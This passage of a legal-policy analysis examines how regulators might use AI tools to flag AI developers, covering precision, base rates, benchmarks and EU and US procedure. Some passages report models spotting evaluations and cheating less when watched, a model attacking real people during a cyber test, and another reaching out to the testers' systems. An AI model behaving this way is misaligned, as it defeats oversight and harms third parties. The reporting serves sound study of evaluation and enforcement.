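Disclosing in an impact assessment that a tool misses annexes is a start, but a judge will want numbers. The most useful number for Brackwater is the tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. People often confuse precision with accuracy, the share of all files that the tool gets right, and the two can differ widely.

### What one flag is worth

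Suppose 20 of the 400 developers have broken the documentation duty. The base rate, the share of checked developers in breach, is then 5 per cent. Suppose also that the tool catches 90 per cent of breaches and has a false positive rate of 10 per cent, so it wrongly flags one compliant developer in ten.

| | In breach | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 38 | 56 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 342 | 344 |
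| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

Only 18 of the 56 flags are correct, so the tool's precision is 32 per cent. The agency could truthfully call the tool 90 per cent accurate, because it gives the right answer on 360 of the 400 files. An official who hears that figure may well think there is a 90 per cent chance that Brackwater broke the law, but if the flag is the only evidence, the chance is about one in three. That is too low for American civil cases, which usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, and for EU courts, which give an accused company the benefit of the doubt.

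The calculation is quicker in odds. Before the tool runs, the odds that a given developer is in breach are 20 to 380, or 1 to 19. The tool is nine times as likely to flag a developer in breach as a compliant one (90 per cent against 10), so a flag multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 19. That is a precision of 32 per cent, as before. A judge can use this method to check an expert's figure, because the multiplier comes from the tool and the starting odds come from the industry. The same tool would have a precision of 90 per cent if half of all developers were in breach, but only 8 per cent if 1 per cent were.

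The agency probably doesn't know how common breaches are. The Commission has had power to fine model providers for only four months, so it has no history of findings to draw on. Its officials could read a random sample of files in full, including files that the tool passed. Reading only the flagged files would reveal the tool's precision but not how many breaches it missed. Without such a check, an agency may learn its tool's precision only after the tool has done harm, as Michigan did with MiDAS, an automated system that accused unemployment claimants of fraud. About 93 per cent of the fraud findings that the state reviewed proved wrong.

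The British government's AI Security Institute built an AI monitor to spot cheating by the models it tests. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then measured misses by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. They still presented the monitor's counts as lower bounds, since it could have missed other cases.

An overall precision figure can also hide large differences between kinds of flag. Suppose 20 of the 56 flags report a missing chapter and 14 of those are right, while 36 report an inadequate description and 4 of those are right. The overall figure is still 32 per cent, but missing-chapter flags are right 70 per cent of the time and inadequate-description flags 11 per cent. Brackwater's lawyers should ask for the precision figure for the kind of flag Brackwater received. The agency should want it too, because it may help the agency's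 case.

### When a second check helps

An agency can check a weak flag again. Suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. On average, it correctly confirms 90 per cent of the 18 correct flags (16.2) and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the 38 false ones (3.8). Precision rises from 32 to 81 per cent, but the agency now misses about 4 of the 20 breaches instead of 2.

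If the second check repeats all the first one's mistakes, it confirms all 56 flags and precision stays at 32 per cent. The agency has doubled its work and learned nothing, although its file now records two checks. Most real second checks fall between these cases. A second check that catches 90 per cent of breaches but repeats half of the false flags raises precision to 46 per cent, so a flag confirmed by both checks is still more likely to be wrong than right.

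Before choosing a second check, the agency has to ask why the first one went wrong. Suppose the upload system cut Brackwater's file off at page 200, and the evaluation results are on page 212. Running the prompt again won't find them, and neither will a different company's model, because both would read the same shortened file. An official who opens the original submission will find them in minutes. If the tool instead misread a table, a different model may well help. Rewording the prompt for the same model is the easiest second check and probably the one most likely to repeat the error.

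The base rate can be very low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's own records for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. A first pass over about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search ended with four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. That is one incident for every 2.3 million transcripts that the first pass picked out.

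That ratio is fine for a search, since having a second reader open a transcript does no harm, but it would be disastrous as a basis for accusations. Anthropic also reports that an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts with internet access that included the fourth incident. The earlier search could not have revealed this gap, which staff found while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluation group.

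### When reviewers are scarce

If an official spends two days checking each file, the 56 flags take 112 working days, 76 of them spent on developers that did nothing wrong. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, examines how such a burden affects enforcement, using a theoretical model of a game between a regulator and a firm. The regulator commits to a detection technology. The firm decides whether to do something harmful and, if the regulator catches and punishes it, whether to pay for a redesign that creates a slightly different violation, which the regulator must then detect separately.

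Because the punishment has an upper limit, the game can settle into one of three patterns: the firm complies, does harm until the regulator catches it, or keeps redesigning. AI monitoring can move a firm from endless redesign to stopping when caught, but only if the regulator invests beyond a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring can create more work without reducing harm, because the regulator keeps catching new versions of the same conduct. If the firm uses AI to make redesign cheaper, the threshold rises.

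The game fits AI developers fairly well. The AI Act caps its fines, and a developer can release a changed model within weeks, which may leave the agency with test results for a model that is no longer used. But the paper doesn't explain how a regulator can tell which side of the threshold it is on.

Its finding about human review is easier to apply. Jin and colleagues find that when officials must review each flag but are too few to do so, the tool's false positive rate matters as much as how intensively it detects. The running example gives a similar result. If the agency can review only 20 of its 56 flags and picks them at random, it will find about 6 breaches. A tool that caught all 20 breaches, with the same false positive rate, would raise that to about 7. Halving the false positive rate to 5 per cent would instead raise it to almost 10.

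This also matters under *Mathews*, because much of the burden of hearing flagged developers comes from the agency's own false flags. A judge could fairly ask what the agency did to reduce them before accepting that burden as a reason to give developers less process.

### AIReg-Bench: how well models read compliance documents

The 90 and 10 per cent in the example are invented. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) is a good place to start for real evidence on language models that read AI Act paperwork. It contains 120 excerpts of technical documentation, each written as if by a company trying to show that its AI system complies with one article of the AI Act. The systems are fictional and cover eight uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch.

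A language model, gpt-4.1-mini, wrote the excerpts. It first described an AI system, then wrote instructions on whether and how that system should break a given article, and finally wrote documentation to match. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. They needed invented documents because companies publish almost no real ones.

Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, judged the excerpts. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how likely it was that the system complied. They also rated how realistic the excerpt was, and the median rating was 4 out of 5. Ten language models then did the same compliance task with nearly the same instructions, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

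Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the median lawyer, with a weighted kappa of 0.863. Kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, because two officials who each pass 90 per cent of files at random will still agree on 82 per cent of them. Agreement no better than chance scores zero, and perfect agreement scores one. The weighted version used here counts a gap of two points four times as heavily as a gap of one. A kappa of 0.863 means that the weighted disagreement between Gemini and the median lawyer was about 14 per cent of what chance would produce. Gemini was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's GPT-5 did almost as well at 0.849, and its o3 mini was the weakest at 0.624.

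The weak models mostly erred in the developer's favour. The o3 mini model scored an excerpt as more compliant than the median lawyer did 54.2 per cent of the time, and as less compliant only 1.7 per cent of the time. Such a tool would seldom accuse a compliant developer, but its failure to flag a file would be weak evidence that the file complied. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned slightly towards scoring excerpts as less compliant. GPT-4o became less lenient when the researchers told it to be harsh and critical, but it did worse on all three of their other measures. An official who rewrites the prompt to make the tool stricter is likely to get different mistakes, and possibly more of them.

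The lawyers also disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.651 on a different measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of readers. It also runs from zero for chance to one for perfect agreement, so the lawyers disagreed about 35 per cent as much as they would have by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised drawing only tentative conclusions below 0.8 and none below 0.667. Much of the disagreement came from two of the six lawyers, one consistently strict and the other consistently lenient. Without them alpha rises to 0.786, but Marino and colleagues kept them in to avoid choosing their data after seeing the results.

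The best model's kappa of 0.863 and the lawyers' alpha of 0.651 do not show that the model outperforms lawyers, because they come from different comparisons. Alpha measures how well individual lawyers agree with one another, whereas kappa measures how well a model agrees with the median of three lawyers' scores, which reduces the effect of any one lawyer's unusual judgment. On one credit-scoring excerpt, the lawyers gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. A model that answered 5 would match the median perfectly, although one lawyer thought a breach was very likely. A fair comparison would score each lawyer against the median of the others in the same way.

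Even a perfect kappa would leave a regulator some way from knowing the tool's accuracy on real companies, for several reasons.

- The median lawyer may be wrong. When the study's authors took their snapshot of the law, in September 2025, no court had interpreted these duties and the technical standards were unfinished.
- The excerpts are short and each concerns a single article. A real file can run to hundreds of pages, and the answer may be in an annex.
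- A language model planned the breaches. Another language model may spot flaws of that kind more easily than the ones that real companies make.
- A document can describe careful testing that never took place. A tool that reads only the document will pass it.
- The duties are those for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management and human oversight. Article 53, under which the tool flagged Brackwater, is not among them.

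Precision also depends on the share of files in the test set that are in breach. About 39 per cent of the lawyers' scores were 1 or 2. If the same share of files in a test set were in breach, the tool in the running example would have a precision of about 85 per cent on that set, while the same tool has a precision of 32 per cent on the regulator's 400 files. An agency that quotes precision from a benchmark to a court should expect this objection.

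The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are likely to do better. The data is public, so an agency can test its own tool on it cheaply, but a newer model may have been trained on the excerpts. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write their documentation to get a favorable result from the tool. A large company with lawyers to draft its documentation carefully might then pass, while a small company with honest but poorly written documentation does not.

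The builder's priorities also affect which errors a tool makes. Marino and Lane designed their automated Inspector to treat passing a non-compliant system as an especially serious mistake, since a missed breach goes unrepaired. That is reasonable for a company checking its own product, where a false alarm wastes some engineering time. An agency that adapts such a tool for enforcement also adopts its preference for false alarms over missed breaches, and each false alarm then affects a developer.

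### Why a test of the model can mislead in either direction

Testing the developer's model avoids the problem of flattering paperwork, but test scores are partly a matter of chance. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. In the earlier benchmark example, a model refused 880 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the pass mark was 950. Chance would move that score by about 20 either way, so it doesn't explain the failure. It could easily explain a failure on a test of only 20 requests, because a model that refuses 95 per cent of such requests in the long run will refuse 18 or fewer out of 20, and so miss the same 95 per cent pass mark, about one time in four.

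Running more tests raises the risk of a false accusation. If a compliant model has a 5 per cent chance of failing any one test, and the agency runs 20 independent tests, the model has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one. A developer accused over one failed test should ask how many others the agency ran.

Test results also depend on how the system is set up. A temperature setting controls how random the model's choices are, and a system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, can make the same model cautious or willing to comply with requests. Companies also run filters outside the model that block some requests before they reach it. The Commission's access rules let officials modify the system's state during a test, so a tester may be examining a model without the protections that customers get. That is a sensible way to study what the model can do. But if the alleged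 breach is poor risk mitigation, the developer will reply that its filters are part of the mitigation, so the tester should also have a score with the filters on.

A model may refuse a blunt question but answer it when it is part of a story or in another language. A test score therefore applies to the prompts the testers chose, and someone has to show that those prompts resemble the ones users write.

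Recent models add a harder problem because they often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test.

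Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the blogger added a line at the top saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The blogger calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative. If they hold, an official who tells the model that it is being tested could measure a much lower rate of cheating than the public would see.

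The tool can also err against the developer, by making a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did. The correct purpose and a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the biggest gaps between tests and real use. Hsu and Arnesen published this on OpenAI's research blog, and OpenAI benefits if regulators believe that tests exaggerate bad behaviour, so an agency should want to see the result repeated elsewhere.

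The two experiments look contradictory, since a plain announcement changed Fable 5.2's behaviour but not that of the six models. They used different models and tasks, and the blogger's line may also have mattered because it hinted at the purpose by mentioning agent behaviour. One sentence in a prompt can change a score by more than the margin that decides a case, so an agency should keep the exact text of every prompt.

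Developers' own figures don't yet let an official correct a test score for evaluation awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts in Anthropic's internal audit of Mythos 5.2 contained signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody knows whether to adjust the score up or down.

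The distortion also varies between companies and over time. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Ranking developers by score may therefore penalize the one whose model is worst at recognizing a test. That developer has a decent equal-treatment argument if it can show that its rivals' models behave just as badly in ordinary use.

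A developer shouldn't expect to defeat a bad test result merely by saying that the model thought it was in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task during a UK AISI cyber test. In replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

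That seems right for showing that a model can do something, but it is less informative about how often the model does it. In another UK AISI test, staff had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model cheated so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. The behaviour was real and worrying, but a regulator can learn little about ordinary tasks from the rate of cheating on an impossible one. A developer should be able to find out that the task was impossible.

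When a score affects a fine, the best check is to compare it with records of how the model behaved with customers. The AI Office may be able to request those records under Article 91. If the test and the records agree, it matters much less whether the model could tell it was being tested. If they differ, the agency will have to explain which one it believes.

### When a competitor's model is the judge

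Few companies make the strongest language models. An agency that uses a language-model tool to investigate one of these companies may therefore end up relying on a model made by the accused company or by a rival.

A rival's model might judge Brackwater more harshly even if nobody intended it, because its training could have taught it to expect documentation laid out like its maker's. If the rival hosts the model, Brackwater's training methods also pass through the rival's computers. The accused company's own model might instead favor its maker, and the company could change the model during the case. The Commission's power to have logging switched off applies to evaluations of the provider's model, so it may not cover an official using that model to read files.

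The nearest EU rules, in Article 3 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, apply to the independent experts the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model, rather than to automated tools. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources, and any earlier evaluation work for the Commission. It must also consider contracts with the provider under investigation, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare interests, keep the material confidential and stay independent throughout the appointment.

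A provider that thinks the expert does not meet the requirements may send reasoned observations, and the Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the provider right. That is a high bar, and the clause that sets it cites the wrong paragraph, apparently by mistake.

None of this mentions software. If Commission staff run the tool themselves, they have appointed no expert and Article 3 doesn't apply. If an expert runs it, the reference to contracts with "any other provider" could in principle cover a paid subscription to a rival's model, because the text has no exception for small contracts. But the Commission only has to take such a contract into account, and it could reasonably decide that an ordinary subscription makes no difference.

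Brackwater has a better argument under Article 41 of the Charter, which requires EU institutions to handle a person's affairs impartially. The EU courts take this to require enough guarantees to exclude legitimate doubt about bias. A tool owned by the accused company's main competitor raises such doubt. In common-law countries, the rule against bias might support a similar complaint. An objection based only on ownership would probably fail if an official had checked the flag independently. The objection would be much stronger if the rival's model had also supplied the reasoning.

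The agency can cheaply prevent most of the problems with using a rival's model. It can run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, so that the model's maker can't see the files or change the model. It can also run the same files through models from two or three companies. If only the rival's model flags Brackwater, the flag is weak evidence. If all the models do, the complaint about the rival is much weaker, although the models may share an error. Anthropic's transcript search used Claude to review Claude's own conduct. That suits an internal search, but a regulator doing the same should add a model from another company.

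### Tests to have on record before the tool runs

If an agency waits until a developer complains to measure the tool's error rate, it will have a reason to want a low one. It should have the following before the tool flags anything.

- The catch rate and false positive rate for each duty, measured on real files that officials read without seeing the tool's output. The sample should include files the tool passed.
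- The assumed base rate, where it came from, and the precision that follows from it, with a low and a high estimate.
- Separate error rates for small developers and for files in each language the agency receives.
- How often two officials reading the same file reach the same answer. If they often disagree, the agency needs to clarify the duty before it measures the tool.
- The result of running the same file through the tool ten or more times, and of running it with pages missing or out of date. Marino and Lane make complete, current and verifiable input a condition of any reliable diagnosis.
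- The share of the first check's false flags that the second check repeats.
- For tests of a developer's model, the number of prompts and the margin for chance, the settings, and the scores with reworded prompts. The agency should also have tried the test on one model that it knows should pass and one that should fail.
- Scores with and without a line telling the model that it is in a test, and some comparison with real use.
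- The name of the company behind the tool's model, its links to any developer under investigation, who can see the files, and what a model from another company made of them.
- The number of flags that officials can properly review in a month, and the threshold that keeps the tool within it.
- The exact version of the model, prompt and threshold behind each of these results, with a rule that any change means testing again.

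## Moving from a flag to a formal accusation

Suppose the fictional regulator has done this testing and expects about 18 of its 56 flags to be correct. It can immediately open files on all 56 without telling anyone, and neither an American nor an EU court is likely to stop it. Its duties grow when it wants to search a company's offices, order a model off the market or accuse Brackwater of a breach.

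### Choosing whom to investigate

Courts mostly let agencies choose their targets, because no agency can investigate everyone and agency officials know better than judges how to use their time. A company that an agency picks by mistake has not yet lost anything that due process protects, and it will have later chances to show that it complied.

Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce, partly because an agency that declines to act is generally not using its power over anyone's liberty or property. Brackwater therefore could not get an American court to review the agency's decision to ignore a rival with the same missing chapter.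 EU courts reach a similar result by different reasoning, holding that a company that broke a rule cannot escape liability by pointing to another that went unpunished. Unequal treatment is a better argument for reducing a fine than for escaping liability.

Even a formal complaint gets little scrutiny when the agency issues it. The FTC needs "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. In 1973 it issued a complaint against eight oil companies, including Standard Oil of California, which sued, arguing that the FTC lacked such reason and had given in to political pressure during a fuel shortage. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), the Supreme Court refused to hear that argument before the FTC's case had ended, because a complaint is not final agency action. The Court treated the complaint as a threshold decision that further inquiry was warranted, and held that the cost of defending the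 case did not justify early review. If the FTC issued a complaint based on a flag that is right one time in three, Brackwater would probably have to go through the whole hearing before a court considered whether the flag was enough.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used a scoring formula to pick tax returns for audit since around 1970, and Congress lets it keep the formula secret. In *Greenberg's Express* (1974), taxpayers claimed that the IRS had singled them out unfairly and wanted to know how. The Tax Court declined to examine what led to the notice of deficiency, the formal letter claiming unpaid tax, because it would decide the tax owed afresh on the evidence at trial. The same reasoning suits a penalty case under California's SB 53, where the attorney general has to prove the violation to a judge. It is weaker where the agency that received the flag also decides whether a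 violation occurred.

Courts also make an exception when an accusation has no evidence behind it. In *Weimerskirch v. Commissioner* (1979), the IRS claimed tax on income from heroin sales. Courts normally presume that such claims are correct, but a federal appeals court refused to do so because the IRS had offered no evidence linking the taxpayer to any sales.

An agency may not choose a target because of race, religion or protected speech. A company that accuses an agency of doing so generally has to show that the agency deliberately treated it differently from similar companies, which is hard when the tool has given every file the same prompt. The tool's inputs deserve more attention, because public criticism of the regulator will probably raise a developer's score if the tool counts press coverage.

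### Can a score justify a search warrant?

In 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. The agency's selection process had picked the firm, and nobody had complained about it. Its president turned the inspector away for lack of a warrant, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one. But the Court made this warrant easier to get than one in a criminal case. The agency can show either specific evidence of a violation or that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

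The Supreme Court has never decided whether an automated score meets either test. An agency that offers a flag as specific evidence will have to explain why it is reliable. The closest precedent may be *Florida v. Harris* (2013), in which the Court held that a drug dog's alert can justify a vehicle search if the dog has performed reliably in controlled tests, and that the defendant may challenge those tests. The Court did not require a minimum success rate. By analogy, a judge might accept a flag with a precision of 32 per cent from a well-tested tool and reject one from an untested tool.

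The flag also has to point to a violation. In *Mar-Jac Poultry* (2018), a federal appeals court refused the safety agency a broader inspection warrant it had sought based on a plant's injury records. Injuries show that work is dangerous but don't establish that the employer broke a rule. Likewise, a poor benchmark score doesn't establish that a developer broke one.

If the agency instead presents the score as a neutral plan, it will need to show the judge which criteria it used and that it applied them to everyone. A fixed rule, such as inspecting the ten providers with the most users, passes easily. A language model's ranking of companies by "overall risk" may not, because nobody can say which criteria the model used.

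Warrant questions come up less often for AI developers than for businesses that agencies inspect in person, because the FTC collects most of its evidence through written demands, which need no warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may demand information because it suspects a violation, or just to assure itself that a company is complying.

### "Reasonable grounds to suspect" in the EU

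Article 75a requires "reasonable grounds to suspect" only for investigations of AI systems. The threshold is even lower for general-purpose models, because the European Commission's implementing regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. Brackwater's file concerns a model, so under these rules the AI Office could write to the company without a flag.

Competition cases are the best guide to what "reasonable grounds" means, because the Commission needs reasonable grounds before it inspects a company's offices. In *Nexans* (2012), the EU's General Court found that the Commission had grounds to suspect a cartel in high-voltage underground and undersea cables, but annulled the part of the inspection decision that covered other kinds of cable. Likewise, a flag on one duty does not give the AI Office grounds to investigate all the others.

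In 2023, in cases brought by the French supermarket groups Intermarché and Casino, the Court of Justice annulled inspection decisions because the Commission had not properly recorded the supplier interviews on which it based its suspicion. A flag raises the same problem if the AI Office cannot produce the prompt, model version and output that made it suspicious, because a court then cannot check whether the Office had grounds for suspicion when it acted.

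Under the AI Act, human experts can also flag a model. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission an alert, which can lead to information requests and evaluations. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must include a justification and the relevant facts. No rule requires an official to record a justification and the relevant facts before acting on a software flag, but an agency that did so would have most of what it needs to defend its suspicion.

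In the EU, as in the United States, a company usually has to wait for a final decision before it can challenge the grounds for opening a case. In *IBM* (1981), the Court of Justice held that a company could not challenge the opening of competition proceedings or the Commission's statement of objections, because both are only steps toward a later decision.

### What the AI Office has asked so far

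The AI Office's known enforcement steps against model providers are all requests for information, which are not formal accusations. The Commission has not confirmed everything the press has reported.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the August requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen did not name them. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Software could check every provider's website for a missing summary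 in minutes, though the Commission has not disclosed how it identified the companies.

Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview from October, gives a different account, in which more than 30 companies first received questions about safety and security, and the copyright questions came later. Euractiv's version is probably right, since it dates from the week of the requests and fits Virkkunen's later remark that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models. The Reuters story also mentions fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, but that ceiling applies to prohibited practices, not to fines under Article 101.

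According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer the first, and that a company that ignores the second risks a fine. Article 101 does not mention a second request, so a developer should not count on getting one.

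The October requests concerned the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the summer. The European Commission named both companies in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. It had asked them about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether any of these incidents affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Members of the scientific panel contributed questions.

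The press had named the companies weeks earlier. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" both. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a further Euronews claim that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged these insufficient. Constantin adds that The Next Web had not verified the report.

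The reports of planned formal cases also rest on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Stanciuc quotes the Commission's spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information", and the Commission had announced no formal proceedings by 6 December 2026.

If proceedings open, the companies will probably dispute whether the AI Act applies at all. Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission might also argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies could answer that they never meant to test in the real world and that their models broke out of a closed environment. No court has ruled on either argument.

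### Preliminary findings and the reply

The preliminary findings that the Commission must send before imposing a fine have to be specific. EU courts hold in competition cases that such a document must set out the essential facts the Commission relies on, and that the final decision cannot rest on objections the company had no chance to address. If the Commission accuses Brackwater of having no evaluation results, then finds them on page 212 and decides they are inadequate, it has changed its accusation and should write to the company again.

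The provider has at least 21 days to reply, compared with at least four weeks in competition cases. The period starts on the first working day after the findings arrive and includes weekends and holidays. If the findings arrived on Friday 18 December 2026, Brackwater's shortest possible deadline would be Monday 11 January. It can ask for more time if it does so before the deadline and gives reasons. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

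The reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or 235,000 characters in all. That is plenty for answering an allegation that a chapter is missing, but it may be tight for a provider contesting the scores from 20 automated tests. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they are purely evidential and proportionate in number and length. An expert's rerun of a test clearly qualifies, but a long argument about evaluation awareness might not, so the provider should put its main points in the 50 pages.

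The provider gets access to the Commission's file only after the Commission sends out the findings, so it has to read the evidence and write its answer in the same three weeks. The regulation provides for a written reply and does not mention an oral hearing.

The rules on electronic filing could help Brackwater, because they require the Commission to tell a sender without undue delay if all or part of a document is unusable, and to let the sender fix it. A file that stops at page 200 may still open normally, so nobody may notice the problem. But if the tool or an official detects that the text breaks off mid-sentence, the Commission would struggle to justify sending an accusation before asking for the rest.

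The Commission may reopen proceedings it has closed against a provider if it based the closure on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

All of this applies to general-purpose models. The procedure for AI systems under Article 75c is still in draft.

### Stopping a model before the case is decided

The Commission can sometimes act before it receives the reply. Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the EU market, before it opens proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act covers, and the Commission must make a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning a finding that looks justified on a first examination.

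The Brackwater flag could not support such an order. A missing chapter creates no urgent danger, and nobody has examined anything yet. Even if a second tool confirmed the flag, the finding would concern only paperwork.

A test of the model itself is a harder case. Suppose automated testing shows that a widely available model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen in 120 of 1,000 attempts. The result is evidence of danger as well as of a possible breach. In *La Cinq* (1992), a competition case, the EU's lower court held that interim measures require less certainty than a final decision does. A score could therefore supply much of the evidence for interim measures, provided officials had checked some of the answers, repeated the test with the provider's filters switched on, and identified the duty the provider seemed to have broken. A score without those checks should not be enough,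 because the Commission has to make a finding and a number does not identify a breach.

The threshold for these orders looks low for what they can do. In competition law, the Commission has to show a risk of serious and irreparable damage. When it used that power against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, it first sent the company its objections and took nearly four months to decide. The AI regulation omits "irreparable" and does not provide for a hearing before the order. The right to be heard in Article 41 of the Charter still applies, and EU courts usually let an authority act without warning only when a warning would defeat the purpose, as with freezing a bank account. A developer cannot hide a model that is already on sale, so the Commission could normally give it at least a few days to respond.

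A developer could also challenge the power itself. The Commission created it in an implementing regulation, under the AI Act's provisions on evaluations and fining procedure. Such a regulation cannot add essential elements to the law it implements. The Commission would reply that Article 93 of the Act already allows it to request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model.

In the United States, the FTC normally has to ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction. The judge considers how likely the FTC is to win, so the developer can challenge the tool's error rate before it loses any sales.

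### MiDAS: accusations nobody received

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Private contractors helped build it, at a reported cost of about $47 million. The software compared the earnings claimants reported with those their employers reported, and opened a fraud case when the two didn't match. In some cases it spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual income. This averaging, or an employer's mistake, could make an honest worker appear to have lied.

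MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. One question was whether the person had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The questionnaire did not explain why the agency was suspicious, and the claimant had ten days to answer. Many claimants never saw it because the agency had sent it to an old address or to an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If a claimant did not answer, the software treated that as grounds for a fraud finding and issued one, often without any official reading the case.

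Michigan could demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest, and it collected by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages. Many claimants learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. The agency demanded nearly $20,000 from Grant Bauserman, whose name is on the main state lawsuit, and took his tax refunds before accepting that there had been no fraud.

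The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, and its later review found that 20,965 of the 22,427 were wrong. The state also reported a 44 per cent error rate in a larger group of cases in which staff had played some part. It refunded about $21 million.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court considered the claimants' lawsuit against agency officials and the contractors. It let the due process claim go ahead, holding that the right to notice and a hearing before the state takes someone's property was already clearly established, so the officials could not claim immunity at that stage. It rejected other claims, including one for equal protection. The claimants later lost on the evidence, and the appeals court upheld that result in 2023.

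Claimants did better in state court. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that claimants could sue the state for damages for violating the due process clause of the Michigan constitution. The state agreed later that year to pay $20 million.

The MiDAS notices were inadequate in delivery as well as content. American law requires an agency to give notice by a method reasonably likely to reach the person. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a state that learns its letter came back unclaimed must take further reasonable steps before selling the person's house. An agency that can see its online message is unopened is in a similar position.

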